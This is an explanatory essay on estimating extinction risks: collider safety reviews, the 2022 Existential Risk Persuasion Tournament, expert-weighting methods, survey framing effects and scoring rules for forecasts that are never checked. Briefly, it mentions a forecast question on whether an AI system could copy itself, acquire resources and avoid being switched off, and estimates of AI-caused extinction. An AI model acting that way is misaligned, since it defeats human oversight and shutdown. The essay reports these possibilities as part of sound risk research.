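In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied to a letter about black holes in *Scientific American* and mentioned that the collisions might produce "strangelets". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the media covered the possibility anyway.

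Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, and nobody has found one. A positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons and do no harm, but a negatively charged one might attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that such a strangelet could eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

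Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they argue that a disaster would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to produce one. They considered the last especially unlikely, because strangelets are cold and fragile and the collisions are extremely hot. Under one model of how strangelets might form, a typical dangerous one would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. The collider would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the probability of producing one in that time would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

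Both groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include some heavy nuclei, have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. However, a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it makes will fly on at high speed and probably break up. The collider's beams meet head-on, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The limit on the risk therefore depends on what one assumes about how strangelets form. If iron nuclei at fairly low energies make them as readily as gold at full energy, the Moon's survival puts the risk over the collider's lifetime below 1 in 50 billion. If making them takes iron at full energy, the limit is 1 in 100,000, and if it takes gold at full energy, there is no useful limit.

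Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since some of these collisions would leave any strangelets they produced moving slowly. The strangelets would drift into star-forming gas, and the resulting stars would later explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the limit is 2 in a billion a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

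This argument also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star. They consider this scenario contrived, and say that anyone willing to assume bizarre enough physics can get round any limit. They regard the theoretical arguments as the real case for safety.

### Kent's criticism

The physicist Adrian Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might be good enough, but he did not find the limits from the Moon and stars reassuring by themselves. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied a risk of 1 in 50 million by the about six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the Moon limits allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

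These figures are upper limits, and the evidence is also consistent with a risk of zero. Kent thinks the risk is zero if current theory is correct. But anyone who relies only on an upper limit has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. Kent thinks it obvious that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, if one accepts the usual principle that a risky loss is no better than a certain loss of the same average size.

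Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists had described their results. A risk of 2 in a billion a year adds up to a high chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years, so the limit could not show that running the collider for that long was safe. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The Brookhaven physicists removed such claims after Kent objected, and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By Kent's account, the government had based its approval of the collider partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

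Even the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. In a note added in 2015, Kent explains that the Brookhaven limits correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival hardly rules out a risk of that size. The note also corrects one of the limits, which Kent's paper had misstated by a factor of two until a reader queried it.

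Alvaro de Rújula, who helped make the 500-million-year estimate, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent took this as a sign that physicists were the wrong people to judge acceptable risk. British policy on radioactive waste aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed people, typically a few to a few hundred, below one in a million a year. Kent extended that standard to the whole world population and arrived at a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or a far stricter one if future generations count.

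Some people at the laboratories preferred to accept any risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid impact, which Kent put at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent disagreed, arguing that a company that killed people could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

Someone could still defend the collider on the basis of its benefits, since physics research sometimes leads to discoveries that save lives. Kent grants this but notes that it is a different defence from calling the risk negligible.

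### The Large Hadron Collider

Dar and colleagues put the safety margin about 53,000 times lower for collisions of lead nuclei at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine that CERN was building near Geneva. By their method, the risk could be as high as roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and they recommended finding better arguments.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used measurements from the Brookhaven collider, which had been running for several years, to assess whether the LHC might produce strangelets. The Brookhaven collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, which is far too hot for strangelets to form easily. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would contain a lower density of the particles needed to build strangelets, so the LHC was less likely than the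 Brookhaven collider to make one.

By then, public concern had shifted to black holes. The LHC cannot make any under Einstein's theory of gravity, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow tiny ones. Ellis and colleagues expected these to disappear at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Physicists broadly accept this prediction, although no experiment has been sensitive enough to confirm it directly.

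If Hawking was wrong and the black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made billions of them, and the charge would have stopped them inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. Uncharged ones could pass straight through the Earth, but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated that black holes able to consume the Earth before the Sun dies would already have destroyed such stars, which astronomers can still see. They found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

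Ord and colleagues praised this way of arguing because each step gives a reason to think the Earth is safe even if the previous step fails. They were less impressed by the earlier reasoning from exploding stars, which took about 30 steps. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the calculated risk. They also cited Tegmark and Bostrom's finding that the Brookhaven reports had ignored observation selection effects, an omission that went unnoticed for five years while the collider ran. Thomas's argument casts doubt on that example, since it implies that people can count their own survival as evidence.

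Ord and colleagues still thought the case for the LHC's safety was incomplete. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low.

The physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody should take such a number at face value, because a mistake in the reasoning is much more likely. But the physicists have a good answer to the 0.15%. An error in the calculation about neutron stars would not make black holes any more likely to form or to be stable. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly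 argued about strangelets that finding a gap in a limit does not make the danger more likely. A disaster needs several things to be true, and there is no evidence for any of them. The remaining worry is that the steps in the argument are not fully independent, since one deep misunderstanding of gravity could undermine more than one of them.

The safety case for the LHC also does not automatically apply to a larger machine, which would need its own calculation. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (2016) considers a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and notes that the relevant evidence from astronomy changes considerably as the energy rises.

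## Whose judgement of the risk should be trusted?

The physicists who assessed the risk from colliders had evidence from the Moon, the stars and earlier experiments. For artificial intelligence and engineered plagues, researchers must rely mostly on judgement. Specialists know the most about a danger, but they may have chosen their field because the danger already worried them. Superforecasters, who have forecast short-run questions accurately in tournaments, have more practice at estimating probabilities, but few have studied how humanity might end. In 2022 researchers asked both groups the same questions and gave them four months to change each other's minds.

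### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a March 2022 paper, Ezra Karger and colleagues warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters must wait so long to learn whether they were right. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran a tournament designed to address this problem. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change.

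Karger explained the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these teams so that each included both groups. Finally, every team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and they wrote more than five million words.

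The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on the questions that would be settled by 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. They also paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. For the later dates, participants earned nothing for giving their own views, but they did earn money for predicting what other participants thought. Most of the medians the institute published summarise the unrewarded views.

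Karger says it took about six months to write the definitions. In earlier work, "AI risk" could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to the death of everyone. In the tournament, a catastrophe was the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
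|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts' figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, and their figures for nuclear weapons come from only about ten specialists in that subject.

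The specialists and the superforecasters agreed almost exactly about causes outside human control, such as asteroids, which have a long record. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher numbers for everything, and this agreement suggests that they do not. On AI and nuclear weapons, the specialists' estimates of extinction were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

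Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI, but thought nuclear weapons much less likely than AI to cause extinction. In Hadshar, a summary of the AI results written with the institute, the main arguments against extinction include that it would be difficult to kill millions of people in very remote places and that people would probably fight back. Those who were more worried replied that an AI system might have many methods, including biological weapons, and would need to succeed only once.

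The superforecasters' median forecasts for disease were even lower: 0.01% for extinction from an engineered pathogen and 0.0018% from a natural one. The organisers collected these forecasts in a separate survey after the tournament because some of their funders worried that a long discussion of the subject would spread dangerous information.

### Who took part

Karger describes the experts as a "convenience sample". The organisers wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts reviewed their publications and work histories to decide who counted as an expert. According to figures discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, against 9% of the superforecasters.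 That movement encourages people to do as much good as they can, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect differences between people in that movement and people outside it.

Selection may also have biased the sample in the other direction. The most worried specialists may have preferred to work on reducing the risks rather than spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they were not joining because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

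About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Karger thinks this had little effect on the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their views, but that it makes any change between the first and last stages hard to interpret.

### Why the groups did not converge

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce an agreed answer, but the two groups did not reach one. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. The gap in percentage points about halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters', down from twelve times. This narrowing may be partly due to the news that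 summer or to some experts leaving.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found the lack of movement in participants' forecasts puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It would make more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the answer. This explanation fits both the finding that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and the finding that they overestimated how worried other people were.

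Both results have a more charitable reading. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially can honestly forecast an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2070, since the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a straight line. People with well-founded beliefs can also overestimate how many others share them. If confirmation bias is the explanation, it could keep the superforecasters' estimates too low as easily as the experts' too high.

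Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for feedback. This person had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Another had wanted to set up calls, and doubted that people change their minds about such complicated subjects in comment threads. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one discussion, an expert relied on Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster dismissed them as the opinion of "one random philosopher".

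The institute then tested whether better conversations would help. It recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were tournament participants with very low forecasts, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and people in effective altruism recommended the concerned group. The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Over eight weeks the two sides read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls, sometimes with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 30. Karger thought the two sides mostly understood each other's arguments by the end, but their forecasts had hardly changed.

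Perhaps they disagreed about the near future, in which case it would soon be clear who was right. To test this, the institute asked them to forecast dozens of questions that would be settled by 2030, and to say how a "yes" or "no" to each would change their view of the risk. The answer to the most useful question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One of the questions shows why. It asked whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a leading system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so the expected rise was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The concerned group would have changed its mind more over this question than over any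 other. The institute asked about one event at a time, so several surprises in the same direction might change people's estimates more. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. The tournament's own forecasts had a similar pattern. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100.

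Karger suspects that general views of the world account for much of the rest. Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. They may have thought civilisation was fragile, or expected AI to make the other dangers worse.

The two groups agreed more when the institute asked where money should go. Both would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, despite their very different estimates of its danger.

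### The first check against events

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts were on questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was about that expected of the participant ranked 97th out of 100.

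However, the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, presumably because many individual errors cancelled out. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule.

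The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. People who expect no dramatic change tend to do well on such questions. The no-change rule would also predict human survival every year, and it would be right every year until extinction happened.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

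| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, having underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on all of these questions, so they were less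 wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views of extinction deserved more weight. But it found almost no relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about AI or any other danger, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

These results don't show that forecasting skill is useless for thinking about extinction. The participants were a fairly uniform group, which makes any effect of skill hard to detect, and there were only 38 questions, spread over several fields. A more basic difficulty, which Karger had noticed before the results came in, is that the people most and least worried about AI gave much the same short-run forecasts. If two people make the same predictions for 2025, the outcomes that year can't show which of them is right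 about 2100.

The results weaken the common argument that superforecasters should be preferred for their better record. They were no more accurate than the experts here, and on AI they were clearly worse. But their errors about AI don't show that the experts' 3% is right, because people can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill everyone. A survey after the tournament helps to separate these two beliefs. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy as much as that would, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So by their own estimates, the superforecasters should become several times more worried if AI progress is fast, but the experts' estimate would still be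 six times theirs. The gap might be smaller if such AI arrived long before 2070, but the survey didn't cover that case.

The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Weighting experts by test questions

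An unweighted median gives the best and worst judges equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate, which they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

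If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall below the range 5% of the time, in its lower part 45% of the time, in its upper part 45% of the time, and above it 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p, the expert's actual shares s, and the number of questions n. Cooke measures the mismatch as

2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

where Σ means adding up the four results. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large through bad luck.

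Suppose three experts each give ranges for ten test questions. The first expert's ranges all contain the true value, five times in the lower part and five times in the upper part, for a score of about 0.55. The second expert has four true values outside the ranges, two below and two above, and the other six are split evenly between the lower and upper parts. That expert scores about 0.10. The third expert has six true values outside the ranges, three below and three above, and scores about 0.002.

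Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score for how narrow the ranges are. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. If the three experts in the example gave equally narrow ranges, the first would count more than five times as much as the second, and the third would hardly count.

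Giving more weight to people who do well on test questions works best when those questions resemble the one that matters. A volcanologist judging how a particular volcano will behave can be tested on past eruptions. There are no past human extinctions to test people on, and it is doubtful that any substitute is close enough. Questions about AI benchmarks test knowledge of the technology, but the tournament showed no link between accuracy on broadly similar questions and views on extinction. If accuracy and worry are unrelated, giving accurate people more weight will usually barely change the group's answer.

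Karger suggests testing people on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. This would show who can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, but not who understands AI or nuclear strategy.

Testing forecasters on rare future events also takes a great many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance when the true chance is 1 in 100. There is a 37% chance that none of them will happen, and the forecaster will look faultless. Even with 300 such events, the chance is about 5%. Evidence on long-range forecasts is thin because the questions can take decades to settle. *Long range subjective probability* studied forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, using questions that Philip Tetlock had put to specialists in 1988 and 1997. Some of them could not be settled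 until 2022.

### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Karger's first thought was that the tournament might have been unnecessary.

The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than the 5% they had given before, a far larger difference than the eightfold one between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

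The lower answers are hard to believe, even though people had some help in giving them. At the highest extinction rate for a typical mammal that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, a species would have roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying out by 2100. An answer of 1 in 15 million would make humans about 2,000 times safer than that, even with nuclear weapons. When the institute repeated the survey without the lowest of the example probabilities, several people chose the new lowest one. They may have picked it because the question gave them no other way to say "very unlikely".

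The experiment also made two changes at once, showing people a list of rare events and asking them to answer in odds instead of percentages. To find out which change mattered more, someone would have to show the rare events to people answering in percentages and ordinary events to people answering in odds.

Format affects readers as well. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews evidence that people generally find the same risk less alarming when it is written as a "5% chance" than as "1 in 20", and less alarming as "1 in 20" than with larger numbers, such as "5 in 100". This may help to explain the survey, because if small percentages sound reassuring, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 2% and believe that it conveys their view. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers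 that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

The way people enter a number can affect their answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open question with a line marked from 0% to 100%, and with a version of the line that showed a magnifier when clicked. Both lines led to fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially from people who were less comfortable with numbers. This is an advantage here because 50% can mean "I have no idea", and 0% may stand for anything from impossible to one in a thousand.

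Knowing the odds of a similar risk can sometimes improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, but changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the right answer at about 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a useful comparison for stings because both kill people every year, but there is much less basis for comparing it with a future AI system.

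As of 2024 the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker on these groups, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had views. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still turn 3% into about 1 in 25,000.

### Later surveys and panels

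Other surveys avoid some of the tournament's recruitment problems. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences, so we at least know which population they came from. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who received that version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Disempowerment covers more than extinction, and the question set no date, so the 5% is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%.

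An audience at Harvard University answered a version of this question before a public event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, with the median answer in the band from 40% to 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI than most, as the paper acknowledges. The question also differed slightly, the audience chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had improved a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys. We can't tell from the two results how much each difference contributed, so it would be wrong to read them as a tenfold rise in concern.

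Publishing on AI does not make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. This could be a reason to give their low estimates less weight. But a survey of only safety specialists would be skewed towards high estimates, since many of them took up the subject because the danger already seemed serious to them.

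The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it can show whether their opinions change as AI does. In 2026 the panel began to return to the tournament's topics. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports members' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, both from any source and as a direct result of AI.

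Recruiting forecasters carefully does not prevent problems with the wording of questions. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one result, because the question involved predicting other people's judgements and readers could easily mistake the answers for direct forecasts of AI progress.

People who need a number for their own work still have to choose one. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help someone create a deadly pathogen. Clancy treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, though he accepts that its forecasts may be wrong. The paper's results depend heavily on whether one uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. Karger advises trying both and being much less confident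 in any conclusion that changes. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

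## Can forecasters be rewarded for honest answers that will never be checked?

The participants in the 2022 tournament earned nothing for the accuracy of their own forecasts of extinction by 2100. Promising to score those forecasts in 2100 would have been worse, because it would have rewarded people for forecasting zero.

### A score that only survivors receive

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p in extinction and reports q, and the organiser will work out their Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, at an agreed date. If humanity survives, the penalty is q². If humanity dies out, the penalty would be (1 − q)², but the forecaster will not be there to suffer it. The expected penalty that matters to them is therefore

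(1 − p)q²

which is smallest at q = 0, whatever p is. Someone with a credence of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063 for reporting it honestly and no penalty at all for reporting zero. If they were sure to live through the event, the same lie would raise their expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.3. A harsher scoring rule doesn't help, because a dead forecaster escapes even the infinite penalty of the logarithmic score.

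*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates the problem with a business example. A manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt this quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. Because a bankrupt firm will not pay, anyone who wants the money does best to answer that there is no risk.

A low chance of being scored doesn't by itself encourage dishonesty. If an organiser picks one forecast in ten at random and scores only that one, every expected penalty shrinks in the same proportion, so an honest forecast still minimises it. With extinction, though, the chance of being scored depends on the outcome, because forecasters can be scored only if it doesn't happen. A catastrophe that leaves survivors distorts forecasts less. A forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.3, and expects a 50% chance of surviving it, minimises their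 expected penalty by reporting 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 0.18.

Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus create the same incentive, because no user would be alive after extinction to benefit from points or rankings. A user who cared only about their ranking would put the probability of extinction at zero. Many users presumably give their real opinion anyway, but for reasons other than the score.

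Organisers could ask forecasters for honest answers and trust them. Lehmann thinks this usually works well, and that any cleverer scheme has to be shown to work better. But a forecaster who earns the same whatever they write has little reason to spend a week on research, so a good scheme has to encourage effort as well as honesty.

### Paying people to predict each other

An organiser who cannot wait for the outcome can pay people now by comparing their answers with each other. The simplest scheme pays two people if their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built an online game that worked this way, giving two players points if they gave a picture the same label. The game labels pictures cheaply, but it discourages players from using special knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because the other player probably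 won't know which kind it is.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried to pay forecasters quickly without giving them a reason to pretend to know less than they do. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team, and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other team to research the question properly and come close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to research it properly too.

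That "if" matters. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, and anyone who does the work arrives at 500 million. Then only 500 million can win, and if the prize is large enough, everyone does the work.

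Karger and colleagues admit that this could go wrong in several ways. Forecasters might think the other team biased and copy the bias, or they might be lazy, or have a friend on the other team. They might also leave out something only they know. If one forecaster has read an important article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. However, a single person who finds the article will not move the team's median unless they persuade their teammates that it matters.

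### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In the first test, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned these people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100, and also asked 17 superforecasters the same questions. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the first group's average, and lower is better. That group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised its average.

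| Group | People | Who would win the prizes | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy reward | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The five closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | 135 |

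Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on this measure, and clearly better than no reward. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates instead of their middle one, Brier scoring did better by a small but statistically significant margin. Both rewards had a modest effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The superforecasters were much further ahead.

Lehmann objects that this was not really a test of reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were competing to predict real events, so anyone who thought the superforecasters were good judges had an obvious reason to aim at the truth. Two teams of equals who can predict only each other don't have the same reason. Neither do people who forecast extinction, because no group's judgement of that risk has ever been checked.

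The second test was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate. Nobody will ever observe what those policies would have done, so Karger and colleagues paid each forecaster according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

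The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of deaths prevented in 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the single policy the forecasters favoured most, a three-week stay-at-home order, although they were considering a stricter order than most American states had imposed.

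The forecasts that assumed no change of policy could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported nearly 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, and the country had already passed 316,000 by the end of September. Two independent teams can agree closely and still make the same mistake. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

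In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed using the method for existential risk by pairing every question about the distant future with one about the other team's answer, so that forecasters would get feedback within days instead of decades. They called such scores a "silver standard" and wanted people to trust them only where they reduced noise or bias or helped to predict things that researchers can measure. Lehmann cites some encouraging evidence about small probabilities. In an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and others, comparing people's forecasts with a combination of everyone's improved their judgements of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

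### Markets that settle themselves

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell tickets that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a group forecast. Settling the tickets normally requires knowing whether the event happened. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that bases payouts on a later forecaster's prediction instead.

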